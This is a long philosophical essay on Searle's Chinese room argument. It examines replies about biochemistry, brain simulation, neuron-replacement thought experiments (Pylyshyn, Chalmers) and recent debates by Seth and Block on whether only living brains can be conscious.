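But a modest kind of information doesn't depend on an interpreter. A tree that has grown for eighty years has about eighty rings, whether or not anyone has counted them. The voltages in a cone vary with the light whether or not a scientist is measuring them. The Churchlands point out that a small mound of fresh dirt signifies a gopher to coyotes as well as to people, and that a certain kind of echo signifies a moth to a bat. The bat can catch the moth without anybody interpreting the echo for it.

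So Boden can say that cones and photodiodes really do have something in common, which doesn't depend on how an observer interprets them. But what they share is still far from intentionality. A tree's rings aren't a thought about its age, and Searle would say that a bat can interpret an echo because it has a brain.

The Texas A&M notes also attribute to Boden the stronger conclusion that informational functions ultimately produce intentionality, whatever substance performs them, though some substances may carry information better than others. The conclusion may be true, but her example of the eye doesn't support it, because the eye's cells pass their information to a living brain.

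### Causes that nobody can explain yet

Searle can also reply that we often know that one thing causes another before we know how. In 1779 the physician Jan Ingenhousz reported that the green parts of plants give off a gas, now known to be oxygen, in sunlight but not in the dark. He was right about the sunlight, although chemists took well over a century to work out the details. Searle can likewise be confident that brains produce mental states without knowing how, since a blow to the head can stop a person thinking and an injury to a limb usually doesn't.

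This is a good defence of the claim that neurons produce intentionality, which Boden accepts, but it does not show that nothing chemically unlike neurons could produce it. Similarly, knowing that leaves make sugar does not show that nothing else can. In 1890 the chemist Emil Fischer made glucose in a laboratory without leaves or chlorophyll.

The glucose Fischer synthesized would sweeten coffee just as well as a plant's, so even sugar doesn't depend on the biochemistry that usually produces it. Searle would rightly point out that Fischer mixed chemicals and didn't run a program, so the example doesn't help strong AI. But it does show that something organisms produce can also have a non-biological source.

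The philosopher Dale Jacquette holds that intentionality is irreducible, which means roughly that we can't analyse it in terms of anything more basic. If he is right, we shouldn't expect to explain it the way chemists explain sugar, as nothing more than carbon, hydrogen and oxygen in a certain arrangement. The comparison with photosynthesis would then be even less apt than Boden thinks. But it would also be a mistake to hope that neuroscientists will eventually show that intentionality is a certain kind of information.

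We couldn't infer anything about silicon from this, though. Physicists don't explain an electron's charge in terms of anything more basic, but they can still find out which particles have a charge because charge has effects they can measure. If intentionality is irreducible, it might still depend on biochemistry, organisation, or both, and we would have to find out which without a definition to guide us.

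### Milk, control and intentionality

Dennett (1980) mocked the comparison with lactation as soon as it appeared, writing in *The Milk of Human Intentionality* that Searle "can't really view intentionality as a marvelous mental fluid" and asking what he was trying to get at. He suspected that Searle was concerned with a conscious agent's inner point of view, and had mistakenly tried to capture it by talking about the brain's internal properties. Zenon Pylyshyn also emphasized the comparison, and Searle told them both that he didn't think of intentionality as a fluid.

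His comparison with liquidity also makes this clear, since liquidity is a feature of water and not something the water produces. So milk and sugar are poor examples. Milk can be taken away from the cow that produced it and stored, but nobody can do this with a belief.

Searle's original sentence mentions "lactation, photosynthesis, or any other biological phenomena", and pumping blood is one of those other phenomena. A computer simulation of a heart won't pump any blood, just as a simulation of a leaf won't make any sugar, but a pump made of plastic and metal can replace a heart without having any of its biochemistry. So even if intentionality is biological, we still have to find out whether it depends on a particular biochemistry, as making milk does, or can be produced with other materials, as pumping can.

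Dennett thought that he and Searle disagreed about what a brain produces. He said most people in AI would answer that it produces something like control. A waitress's brain, for example, guides her hand to the plate and her feet around the chairs. If brains produce control, a computer can actually produce it, not just simulate it. An autopilot connected to a flight simulator only simulates flying, but the same autopilot can be connected to an aeroplane and control it.

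Searle replies, in effect, that a machine could control a body perfectly without intentionality, like the robot he calls a mechanical dummy. Dennett answers that control would then be the brain's main product and intentionality only one way of achieving it, so natural selection would have favored ancestors who had the control alone just as much. Searle can accept this too. Animals had to get to food somehow, and the way that evolved may involve thoughts about food.

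Neither comparison can settle the dispute, because each convinces only people who already hold a matching view of intentionality. The comparison with an autopilot will appeal to those who think a belief is a state that plays a certain part in guiding what someone does, and the comparison with a cow will appeal to those who think a belief is something further that brains happen to produce.

### Whether it is obvious that silicon can't think

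Boden also complains that Searle relies on untutored intuition when he prefers neuroprotein to metal and silicon. She points out that scientific discoveries may change such intuitions.

Photosynthesis itself is a good example. Someone who had never heard of it would hardly guess, from looking at a green pigment, that it could help turn air and water into food. It may seem natural to us now that chlorophyll helps make sugar, because we learnt it at school.

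The brain doesn't look suited to thought or perception. It is soft, wet and greyish, with no moving parts. Aristotle, who had dissected many animals, thought that it cooled the blood and that people perceived things with their hearts. We know he was wrong from evidence about injuries, strokes and nerves, not from how brain tissue looks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a science-fiction story that Steven Pinker used to make this point. Aliens whose bodies are quite unlike ours discover that human heads contain meat, and they can't believe that meat thinks. The story makes it easier to imagine somebody finding neurons as unpromising as Searle finds beer cans, but it doesn't support Pinker's own view that the brain's causal powers seem to lie in the patterns of connections that process information.

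If our intuitions about matter and mind are unreliable, then the feeling that a talkative, friendly robot must have a mind is unreliable too. So we can't conclude that silicon probably can think.

In his 1980 commentary, Ned Block wrote that the force of Searle's argument against programs also depended on "intuitions that certain entities do not think". He said that we sometimes can and should overrule such intuitions, and that we might have to adjust our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. A natural kind is a class of things that belong together because of what they are like, whether or not people have noticed.

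For example, people used to think that whales were fish. Whales have fins and live in the sea, but biologists found that they breathe air, feed their young on milk and are related to other mammals. Most of us have since changed how we use the word "fish". If scientists found that a robot had the same mechanism behind a person's understanding of Chinese, we might reasonably change how we use "understand", even if the robot still struck us as a heap of metal.

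But this sort of discovery could also favour Searle. People call iron pyrites fool's gold because it looks like gold but isn't. A robot might turn out to resemble a Chinese speaker in the same superficial way. Block's remark rightly leaves this possibility open and makes the answer depend on what researchers find inside.

### The luminous room

According to the philosopher Paul Thagard, every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. The Churchlands' luminous room comes close to being the opposite of the Chinese room. In it, a man waves a magnet in the dark and concludes that electromagnetic waves can't be light. The Churchlands designed the man's argument to match Searle's line by line.

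| Searle | The man with the magnet |
|---|---|
| Computer programs are formal. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
| Human minds have mental contents. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Syntax by itself is neither the same thing as semantics nor sufficient for it. | Forces by themselves are neither the same thing as luminance nor sufficient for it. |
| So programs are neither the same thing as minds nor sufficient for them. | So electricity and magnetism are neither the same thing as light nor sufficient for it. |

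The conclusion on the right is false, because light does consist of electromagnetic waves. The mistake is in the third line, which the man believes because he has watched forces at work in his own room and seen no light.

If a man moves a magnet up and down once a second, he produces waves about 300,000 kilometres long, more than three-quarters of the distance to the Moon. Orange light has a wavelength of about 600 nanometres and oscillates about 500 trillion times a second. Human eyes respond to the orange light but not to the man's waves.

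Churchland and Churchland imagine Maxwell trying to explain this to a sceptical audience in the 1860s. He says the magnet is moving much too slowly. The sceptics answer that speed has nothing to do with it, because according to his own theory the room already contains everything essential to light. He then says the room is full of light, but of a kind too feeble to see. They laugh and tell him it's pitch-black in there.

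The Churchlands think all Maxwell can do is insist that the third line begs the question, that nobody can learn anything about the nature of light from the dark room, and that only research will show whether electromagnetic waves behave exactly as light does. They recommend the same answers to defenders of classical AI. They also mention Bishop Berkeley, who couldn't see how compression waves in the air could be sound, and Blake and Goethe, who found it inconceivable that light could consist of small particles.

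Pinker thinks speed is the important point. On his view, Searle has slowed the computation down until we no longer recognise it as understanding, just as the man has slowed the waves down until nobody can see them. But we have a theory of what slow and fast waves have in common, and a suitable instrument could detect the slow ones, whereas we have no instrument that could detect slow understanding in the Chinese room.

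Searle's answer, that symbols as such have no physical powers, doesn't help him if the question is whether a silicon chip could support a mind. Someone who looks at a chip and finds it obvious that it couldn't think is in much the same position as the man in the dark.

A system's size, like its speed, can make it hard to imagine. The Churchlands calculate that Searle's Chinese gym would need about a hundred trillion people, one for each neuron and one for each connection between neurons. That is more than the population of ten thousand Earths, so Penrose's India would be far too small. It is hard to see how anyone could have a reliable intuition about what such a crowd could or couldn't do.

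However, Maxwell had quantitative evidence that supporters of thinking computers lack. From electrical measurements, he had calculated a speed for electromagnetic waves that was within two per cent of the speed Hippolyte Fizeau had measured for light. Sceptics had to dismiss this agreement as a coincidence. Nobody has made a comparable prediction about understanding, so the luminous room gives us good reason not to trust the impression that the Chinese room contains no understanding, but it isn't evidence that the room contains any.

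### Lemons and limes

Boden's reply removes one reason for thinking that biochemistry is essential to the mind, but it doesn't settle whether biochemistry is essential. The history of scurvy illustrates that a claim can be true even if an argument for it fails.

By the end of the eighteenth century, the Royal Navy knew that lemon juice prevented scurvy, but nobody knew how. Many people thought the acid prevented the disease. In the 1860s the navy replaced lemons with West Indian limes, which were just as acidic but contained much less vitamin C, and in 1875 sailors on an Arctic expedition fell ill with scurvy despite their lime juice.

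A sailor who insisted that only lemons could prevent scurvy would have been wrong, since fresh meat and factory-made vitamin C also prevent it. But those who chose limes were also wrong to assume that the property of lemons they understood best was the one that prevented scurvy.

Information is the property of neurons that we understand best. Boden has some evidence that it is also the property that matters for intentionality, because the information neurons carry explains a good deal about how people see and hear. But nobody has yet explained how that information makes a thought about a hamburger be about a hamburger. Until someone does, we can't tell whether a silicon brain that carried all the same information would have intentionality.

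## Whether a working copy of a brain would understand

Schank's programs answered questions by consulting scripts, which don't resemble the activity of neurons. In the brain simulator reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley and MIT, the computer instead copies each firing of each neuron in the brain of a native Chinese speaker while she reads a story and answers questions about it. Supporters argue that if she understands the story, a machine that processes it in exactly the same way must understand it too.

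Searle thought this an odd reply from a supporter of strong AI. The attraction of strong AI was that researchers could explain the mind without first learning how the brain works, but they would need to know nearly everything about a brain to copy it in this much detail. He also thought the copy would understand nothing.

### The man at the valves

To show this, Searle changes the room again. The man now has an enormous set of water pipes, arranged like the neurons in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese symbols come in, he looks up in his English program which valves to open and close. Once he has worked all the right valves, the answer comes out at the far end of the pipes. Searle finds it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese.

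The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this verdict rests on more than the man's ignorance. In the original room he did all the computer's work himself, so his report was at least about whoever was doing the work. Here the pipes do most of the work, and he can't report on them. The verdict therefore depends on an intuition, much like Leibniz's about the mill, that waterworks don't understand stories. A similar intuition would count against brains too.

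Searle tries to make the man's report relevant again by removing the pipes. He says the man could, in principle, work out in his imagination what each pipe would do and still understand no Chinese. Supporters of the systems reply would answer as they did when Searle had the man memorise the rule-book. The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises Jack Copeland's argument that this sort of reasoning contains a separate fallacy.

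Searle insists that a simulation need not share the properties of what it simulates. If a computer simulates a storm, we can't infer from the storm being wet that the computer is wet, or from the computer being dry that the storm is dry. These two inferences are logically equivalent, so anyone who rejects one has to reject the other. But Searle relies on an inference like the second when he argues that because the man simulating a network of neurons doesn't understand Chinese, the network doesn't either.

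Searle has a partial defence. Supporters of strong AI say that whatever runs the right program understands, so against them he can fairly treat a man who simulates the network as if he were the network. But the man's failure to understand doesn't count against the view that the pipes understand because of what actually happens in them. That view doesn't imply that a man who only imagines the pipes would understand anything.

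Andy Clark defended functionalism at this more detailed level in 1991. He agreed with Searle that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, and thought the program lacked the "variable and flexible substructures" that matter in a brain. He thought functionalists should look for the mind in something closer to a network of neurons.

### Storms, hearts and lamps

Searle's general point that simulating a process is different from carrying it out is hard to deny. A simulated leaf makes no sugar, and a simulated storm makes nothing wet. Searle thinks a simulation of understanding likewise produces no understanding.

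It isn't always clear what counts as a simulation, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia asks whether an artificial heart simulates a heart or is a heart made of different materials, and whether people with artificial legs walk or only simulate walking. An artificial heart pumps real blood around the body. Most people would say that a woman with artificial legs walks, since she puts one foot in front of the other and gets where she is going.

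David Chalmers proposed in 1996 that a simulation of something is the real thing if being that thing is an organisational invariant, a property that depends only on a system's pattern of causal organisation. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies such a pattern by listing a number of parts, the states each part can be in, and how these states depend on earlier states and outside inputs, without specifying what the parts are made of.

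Suppose, for example, that a lamp has three switches and lights up when at least two of them are on. The pattern consists of four parts with two states each, and a rule that connects the lamp with the switches. A plumber could reproduce it with three taps and a tank that overflows when at least two taps are running, and a programmer could use four places in a computer's memory. In every version the fourth part follows the majority of the other three, so following the majority is an organisational invariant. Giving light isn't one, because the tank gives none. A computer that simulates the lamp therefore really does follow the majority, but the simulation doesn't produce the lamp's light.

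The test correctly rules out wetness as an organisational invariant, because the same pattern of causes as in a storm could occur in something dry. It also rules out pumping blood, because a simulated heart pumps no blood. The success of artificial hearts therefore doesn't support strong AI.

To apply the test to understanding, we have to know whether understanding is an organisational invariant, which is what Searle and the functionalists disagree about. A functionalist can say that it is, at least if the pattern includes the right connections with the world, so a good enough copy of a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese. Searle thinks understanding also depends on what neurons do apart from fitting this pattern, so the copy would be like the simulated storm. Chalmers has a separate argument for his own answer.

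### From the first neuron to the last

In his 1980 commentary on Searle, Zenon Pylyshyn imagined surgeons replacing more and more of the cells in your brain with chips that have the same inputs and outputs. If Searle is right, Pylyshyn wrote, you would probably keep speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it", a consequence he found astonishing.

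Suppose the patient is the waitress from Chengdu, and a customer has just asked her whether his hamburger is burnt. The surgeons first replace one neuron with a chip. The chip converts the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring cells into digital form, calculates how the neuron would have responded, and sends out the same signals at the same moment. Her other neurons work as before. She looks at the hamburger and says 焦了, "It's burnt."

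The surgeons then replace the neighbouring neuron. The two chips can communicate by wire, so the surgeons remove the equipment that converted signals into chemicals between them. As they go on, whole regions of her brain lose their biochemistry except at the edges. When they have replaced half of her neurons, she still says 焦了. They then replace the last neuron, leaving only chips between the nerves from her eyes and the nerves to her tongue. She says 焦了, apologises and takes the plate away.

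Whitmer simply assumed that a brain would keep its intentional states through an operation like this. The replacement argument tries to show that it would:

1. At the start, the waitress understands what she says.
2. Each chip does what its neuron did, so the rest of her brain and her behaviour carry on as before.
3. If she understands nothing at the end, her understanding either stopped all at once, when the surgeons replaced some particular neuron, or faded away.
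4. It is hard to believe that it stopped all at once.
5. It is hard to believe that it faded while everything she said and did stayed the same.
6. So she probably still understands at the end.

Chalmers makes a similar argument about conscious experience rather than meaning. If replacing one neuron with a chip could make all of a person's experience vanish, the surgeons could switch back and forth between the two, and her experience would disappear and return each time. They could also look for the few molecules inside the neuron that made the difference. Chalmers thinks this would require a sudden break in the laws of nature unlike any we know of.

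To see what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is about half silicon, at a basketball game. With a normal brain, Joe would see bright red and yellow uniforms. If experience fades, perhaps he sees tepid pink and murky brown, hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and feels only a twinge instead of a throbbing headache. But he still exclaims about the bright colours and complains about the noise, because his brain is organised like a normal one. Joe would then be conscious and rational, but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers finds it much easier to believe that Joe's experience hasn't faded at all.

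Experience does fade in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, but that person also stops answering questions. Some blind patients believe that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's isn't.

The argument may remind readers of the old puzzle that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap by taking grains away from a heap one at a time. Chalmers answers that the puzzle depends on ignoring the vague cases between heaps and single grains. He accepts that a gradual series of cases could connect a conscious brain to an unconscious one, but he gives an independent reason to doubt that anybody could be in Joe's position.

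It is less clear that the argument works for meaning. People can partly understand a word, and often misjudge how well they do. A customer may think he knows what "medium rare" means and learn that he was wrong when his steak arrives. But his mistake affects what he expects and how he reacts, whereas the waitress uses the word 焦 ("burnt") as well as ever. On theories that tie meaning to causal connections or to history, the meaning hasn't faded, because burnt food still causes her to say 焦 and she learnt the word as a child.

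Searle rejects those theories and ties meaning to consciousness. For him, whether she still means anything by her words depends largely on whether she can still think consciously, so an argument about experience is relevant. If Chalmers is right that her experience survives, Searle loses his main reason for saying that her words no longer mean anything.

### Searle's patient

Searle discusses a case like this in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Doctors put silicon chips into the brain of a patient who is going blind, and as the brain deteriorates they go on until they have replaced all of it. Searle thinks that logic allows for several outcomes:

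- The patient's mental life continues as before.
- The patient's consciousness gradually shrinks to nothing, but his behaviour stays the same.
- The patient's mental life continues, but he slowly becomes paralysed, and the doctors conclude that he is brain-dead.

Searle asks his readers to imagine how the patient would experience his shrinking consciousness. The doctors hold up something red and ask the patient what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say, "I see a red object in front of me." Searle concludes that consciousness and behaviour can exist without each other.

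The paralysed patient isn't a problem for Chalmers, because chips that paralyse somebody aren't doing what his neurons did. He objects to the case of the patient who wants to cry out, because this patient has a new belief, a new desire and a feeling of amazement, and nothing in his brain could correspond to them. His remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done if he were looking contentedly at the red object, and Searle presumably doesn't think that the chips have these mental states.

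Searle can avoid this objection because he describes the case more loosely than Chalmers does. He says the chips duplicate the inputs and outputs of the whole nervous system, which doesn't imply that each chip does the work of one neuron. If the chips were organised differently, the remaining neurons might be doing something new, and there might be a frightened patient who had lost control of his mouth. But this brain wouldn't be a neuron-by-neuron copy, in which the remaining neurons would never receive a signal that anything was wrong.

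Searle could also drop the claim that the patient would be amazed, and say that his experience fades without his realising it. Searle would then have to accept that there could be people like Joe, which may be less of a problem than Chalmers thinks. We believe rational people are roughly right about their own experience because of the people we know, all of whom have neurons. Joe would exclaim about the bright uniforms whether or not his experience had faded, because the chips preserve whatever made him exclaim before. If we don't trust the reports an all-silicon brain produces about its own experience, we need some reason to trust those a half-silicon brain produces.

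Chalmers admits that he hasn't proved his principle conclusively. He is trying to show that anyone who rejects it has to accept something implausible.

### A switch between two circuits

Chalmers has another argument that he thinks is stronger. Suppose a person sees red when she looks at an apple, while a silicon copy of her brain produces an experience of blue. We can construct a series of brains between the two, with 10 per cent of the neurons replaced, then 20 per cent, and so on. The experience could not change from red to blue in ten steps that were all too small to notice. So two neighbouring brains must have noticeably different experiences, even though they differ in only a tenth of their parts.

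Surgeons now build the silicon version of that tenth and install it as a spare in the brain that still has the neurons. A switch determines whether the neurons or the chips affect the rest of the brain. If the two brains have different experiences, the apple should change colour for the patient each time somebody flips the switch. But the rest of her brain gets the same signals either way, so she doesn't jump, mention a change or lose the thread of her conversation. Chalmers finds it extremely implausible that anyone could miss such a change while paying full attention. The same reasoning applies if the chips make her experience fainter instead of changing its colour.

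Chalmers adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time. If experience depended on such details and not just on organisation, our experiences might be changing constantly without our noticing. Searle could answer that only some chemical details matter, and that these stay the same while a person is alive. That may be true, but he can't say which ones.

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima reply to Chalmers in *Let's Dance!* that his argument equivocates. The word "notice" does need care. To notice that an apple has changed colour, a person has to compare it with the apple she remembers. If flipping the switch also changes how she remembers the apple, she won't find any difference, so it is less surprising that she doesn't mention one.

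Chalmers thinks somebody could in principle perform this experiment, and he predicts that the patient would report seeing a constant red. Anyone who thinks her experience changes should predict the same report, since the switch doesn't affect what she says. So the experiment couldn't settle the matter for anyone but the patient.

If the argument works for chips, it also seems to work for people who do the chips' job. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a patient whose artificial neuron is controlled by radio from the Chinese room. When signals reach the neuron, a light goes on in the room, and Searle follows a program to determine which switches to operate. As the patient loses more neurons, Searle takes over their work too.

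Chalmers similarly imagines surgeons replacing each neuron with a tiny person. Each person then takes over the work of more neurons, keeping written records of their states, until one man does it all. Chalmers doesn't expect this man to have the patient's experiences because, like Haugeland's demon, he only helps the neurons' states affect one another.

This is roughly the Chinese room with a brain simulator as its program, and some people will find the result so incredible that they reject the argument. But replacing chips with people isn't obviously a more suspicious step than replacing neurons with chips. The clearest difference is speed, since one man couldn't keep up with the patient's body. Chalmers concedes that his switch can't directly compare a fast circuit with a much slower one, but he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what an experience was like.

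### Chips that nobody could make

All of this assumes that the chips are possible. In 1992 Searle granted that a mind could logically survive the replacement of its neurons, but he thought it empirically absurd to suppose that silicon could duplicate all of a neuron's causal powers. In 1990 he had called the question of silicon "up for grabs".

Chalmers replies that we already have artificial arms and legs, and that it wouldn't matter much if artificial neurons were impossible for some technical reason, such as a lack of space in the skull. If silicon can't do a neuron's job at all, no silicon brain will ever have the same organisation as ours. That wouldn't make his principle false, because the principle applies only to systems that have the same organisation.

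This defence makes the principle less useful to anyone who wants to build a mind. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is compatible with laws of nature under which nothing without neurons, glia and similar cells could ever be conscious, because no other material could have the required organisation. Like Searle's harmless claim that anything with a mind must have powers equal to a brain's, the principle could be true even if every attempt to make a mind out of silicon failed.

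A program might also be unable to copy a brain because the brain does something no program can. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions Copeland's suggestion that some of the brain's basic operations may not be routines that a clerk could carry out by hand. Real randomness is a possible example, since computers normally use numbers that only look random. Chalmers says there is little evidence that neurons do anything uncomputable. But if they did, Searle's man couldn't run the brain's procedure either, and Mark Sprevak concludes that Searle couldn't use the Chinese room against the theory that the brain is a machine that does uncomputable things.

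Dennett suggested in 1987 that chips might fail simply because they would be too slow. He cited an estimate that the brain carries out 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 100,000 times as many as the parallel computers of the day. A single AI chip can now do more than that, though its operations may not be comparable with a neuron's. But Dennett also considered that each neuron might use its own molecules to compute when to fire. A chip would then have to imitate molecules much smaller and faster than its own parts, and it might not be fast enough.

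The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás told Dennett that a neuron couldn't make use of its molecules' speed, because their effects would spread too slowly through the cell. Dennett called his own suggestion inconclusive at best, but he was still willing to bet that only an organic brain could control a robot as clever as C-3PO in *Star Wars*.

### Controlling a body and having a mind

Dennett's bet was again about control, though it sounds like something Searle might have said. If chips can't control quick, intelligent behaviour, anybody can see that by watching the robot walk into a wall or take an hour to answer a question. Searle cared about a further power to produce mental states, and said that a robot without it might get about successfully and still be a "total zombie".

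Dennett compares two machines that run the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and about a million times slower. Only the fast machine could guide a body through the world, so, he says, we could claim that it literally has a mind and deny that the slow one does. So he thinks the material can matter, but only because of what it lets the machine do.

Dennett complains, much as John Marshall had, that nobody could ever detect in anyone else the further power Searle attributes to brains. If surgeons opened your head and found chips, you would know that chips could produce a mind, because you have one, but this wouldn't settle the matter for anybody else. Dennett also asks how Searle can be sure that all human brains have this power. Perhaps the brains of left-handed people produce the right behaviour but no mind, and asking left-handed people whether they have minds wouldn't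 help.

In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle says that similar causes have similar effects. This is a good reason to think that left-handed people have minds, since their brains are very similar to those of right-handed people. Searle also describes how neurophysiologists might investigate consciousness in other animals. Suppose they found that people always lost consciousness when something in the brain, x, was removed and regained it when x was put back. If snakes had x and mites didn't, it would be reasonable to conclude that snakes were conscious and mites probably weren't.

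This method couldn't show whether a chip in place of x would keep someone conscious. The scientists know that removing x makes people unconscious because the people stop responding and later say that they remember nothing. Suppose the scientists replaced x in the waitress's brain with a chip that had the same effects on her other neurons. She would go on serving customers and say that she felt fine, so the chip would pass the test that the scientists used to identify x. Searle could insist that she might still be unconscious, but the experiment couldn't show whether he was right.

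### What natural selection could favour

Dennett had already objected that natural selection would have favoured control of behaviour just as much without intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that, on Searle's account, it is puzzling that creatures with genuine understanding evolved.

It is a little too strong to assume, as the objection requires, that natural selection can favour understanding only if it makes a difference to behaviour. Two animals might behave in the same way while one needed much less food to run its brain, and natural selection could favour that one. If understanding produced clever behaviour using little energy, it could spread for that reason.

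Searle also has a more direct answer, which is that evolution may have produced the behaviour by producing understanding, even if other ways were possible. People carry oxygen in their blood with iron-based haemoglobin, while octopuses use copper-based haemocyanin. If haemocyanin had carried oxygen just as well in our ancestors, with no greater disadvantages, natural selection couldn't have favoured haemoglobin over it. But we still wouldn't call haemoglobin useless or find it mysterious that we have it, because it carried oxygen for our ancestors and they passed it on. Understanding may similarly have helped our ancestors to find food and avoid predators, even if a brain made of water pipes, which no animal could have grown, could have done the same for them.

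This seems to answer the objection about evolution well, but haemoglobin also makes blood red, and the redness doesn't help to carry oxygen. When the surgeons replace the waitress's neurons with chips, the chips send all the signals the neurons would have sent, so whatever the chips lack made no difference to those signals. If they lack understanding, Searle has to explain how her understanding ever helped her do anything, instead of merely accompanying the work like the redness of blood.

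Searle can say that understanding has its effects through the brain's signals, just as water's liquidity lets it fill a jug through the movements of its molecules. A functionalist will then ask why the chips, which send the same signals, don't produce understanding too.

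## Which features of living brains might matter

Searle never said which of a neuron's causal powers a silicon chip might lack. Several philosophers and neuroscientists have since suggested candidates. However, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel points out in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* that it isn't always clear what property animals have that computers lack, or why it matters.

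Most of these suggestions are about consciousness. Even *Peirce's revenge on the Chinese Room*, a recent paper on Searle's thought experiment, opens with the dispute over whether consciousness depends on what a system is made of. But unless understanding has to be conscious, a feature of living brains might be essential to feeling hungry and irrelevant to knowing what 汉堡 ("hamburger") means.

The man in the room has a healthy, waking brain but doesn't understand Chinese. A feature that all such brains share therefore can't be sufficient for understanding Chinese, and is at most necessary.

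### Staying alive

Anil Seth is a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, where Boden taught. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), he borrows Searle's term "biological naturalism" but uses it for the claim that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He doesn't insist on carbon, so a living thing with a different chemistry might be conscious.

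Seth doubts that anybody could separate what a brain does from what it is, as engineers separate software from hardware. Engineers do this deliberately, so that a program gives the same result on any machine that runs it. But some neurons seem to fire partly to prevent a build-up of harmful oxygen compounds inside them, so a neuron that helps the waitress recognise a burnt bun may also be keeping these compounds in check. Other neurons signal with nitric oxide, a gas that passes freely through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places.

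These examples make it harder to copy a brain, but they don't show that life matters to consciousness. Seth's positive argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What a person consciously perceives is her brain's best guess about what is causing its sensory signals. The brain improves the guess by reducing the errors in its predictions.
2. The brain makes similar predictions about the body, mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Moods and emotions depend on these predictions.
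3. This regulation goes all the way down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and the membranes around them.
4. A cell's efforts to maintain itself also amount to reducing a kind of prediction error.
5. So conscious perception is continuous with staying alive, and probably depends on it.

The process in the third step is called autopoiesis, or self-production. A car factory makes cars but not itself, and a computer doesn't make itself either.

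The fourth step relies on the free energy principle, a controversial theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. A living thing can survive in only a few of the states it might be in, as a fish has to stay in water. According to the principle, organisms stay in these states by keeping their variational free energy low, which is roughly a measure of how far their sensory signals differ from their predictions. Seth suggests that this may in some sense be the same as the free energy that drives a cell's metabolism. He admits that people still argue about what the equivalence means and about the principle's larger claims.

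Even if the first four steps are right, the fifth goes far beyond them. Liver cells rebuild themselves too, and presumably a liver isn't conscious. Seth accepts that some living things have no experiences and leaves open what distinguishes them from those that do. But that difference may be what makes something conscious, and it might not require life.

One comment on *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness* argues that the free energy principle, if correct, makes it *more* likely that language models are conscious. One reason to think so is that developers train these models by reducing their errors in predicting text. Seth would answer that an algorithm for reducing errors is only a weak version of what happens in an organism. Unlike an organism, a model doesn't starve if it predicts badly, but we still need a reason to think that the risk of starving makes predictions conscious.

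In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth explores might not be unique to living systems. Seth himself describes an example. Adrian Thompson used a trial-and-error method modelled on natural selection to configure electronic chips. Some of the chips worked only because of where their components lay in relation to the power supply, and others worked only at a certain room temperature. So the behaviour of a chip that nobody thinks is alive can also depend closely on its physical details.

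Another commentary, *Diverse Intelligence*, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and to the surprising abilities of very simple systems. It concludes that we are unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. Seth uses some of the same examples to support his own view, including small clumps of frog cells that organise themselves and move in ways nobody would have predicted from their normal role in a frog. These clumps show that living cells can do more than we thought, but they don't show that only living cells could do it.

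Part of Seth's case can be tested. Researchers can measure whether a high-level description of a system leaves out anything that would help predict what the system does next. For a properly working computer, a programmer who knows the program and its current state can't improve the prediction by learning about individual electrons. If neuroscientists could predict a brain's activity much better by measuring its metabolism as well as its firing, that would support Seth's claim that the two are hard to separate.

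Testing whether metabolism matters to *consciousness* is harder. The biochemist Nick Lane proposes that anaesthetics work by disrupting mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply most of its energy. If a drug did this and made people unconscious while their neurons fired exactly as before, Lane would have remarkable evidence that metabolism matters. But such a patient would presumably go on talking to the surgeon, and we wouldn't think she was unconscious. If the drug also changes the firing, we can't tell which change matters, just as with alcohol.

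Seth concedes a good deal on understanding. He takes intelligence to be a matter of what a system does, so a sufficiently accurate simulation of it may be the real thing. In a note, he makes a suggestion close to the robot reply, that language models might need a body and surroundings to genuinely understand anything, whether or not understanding has to be conscious.

Metabolism might still matter to the part of understanding that depends on having needs of one's own, which Sloman thought early story programs lacked. But a robot could also have something to lose, such as the charge in its battery. Seth allows that robots could regulate themselves in real, non-biological ways, though they wouldn't rebuild their own parts as cells do.

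### Signals that change from electrical to chemical

Ned Block doesn't think the material matters in itself. His 2025 paper "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" distinguishes a role from its realizer. As he explained on Sean Carroll's podcast *Mindscape*, a role is what a system computes and what causes what in it, and its realizer is the mechanism that carries it out. Gears and electrical relays can both add, so they are different realizers of the same role. Block suggests that consciousness may need a particular kind of realizer. He considers this as plausible as the view that the right computation is enough, but says he doesn't have strong evidence for it.

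Neurons use ions such as calcium and potassium. Block thinks that something with different ions, or perhaps even silicon, might have similar mechanisms and so be conscious. He asks whether consciousness requires mechanisms of this kind, rather than whether it requires the particular materials found in brains.

He doesn't claim to know which mechanism matters, but he discusses one candidate, the way brain signals keep changing from electrical to chemical and back. A signal travels along a neuron electrically. At most junctions, the neuron then releases a chemical that makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire. Signals in a computer chip don't alternate in this way.

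According to *Does consciousness require biology?*, a blog post about the paper, Block considers two things that chemical junctions do. They let one neuron inhibit another, though he admits that some purely electrical junctions can do this too. They also make learning possible in animals' brains.

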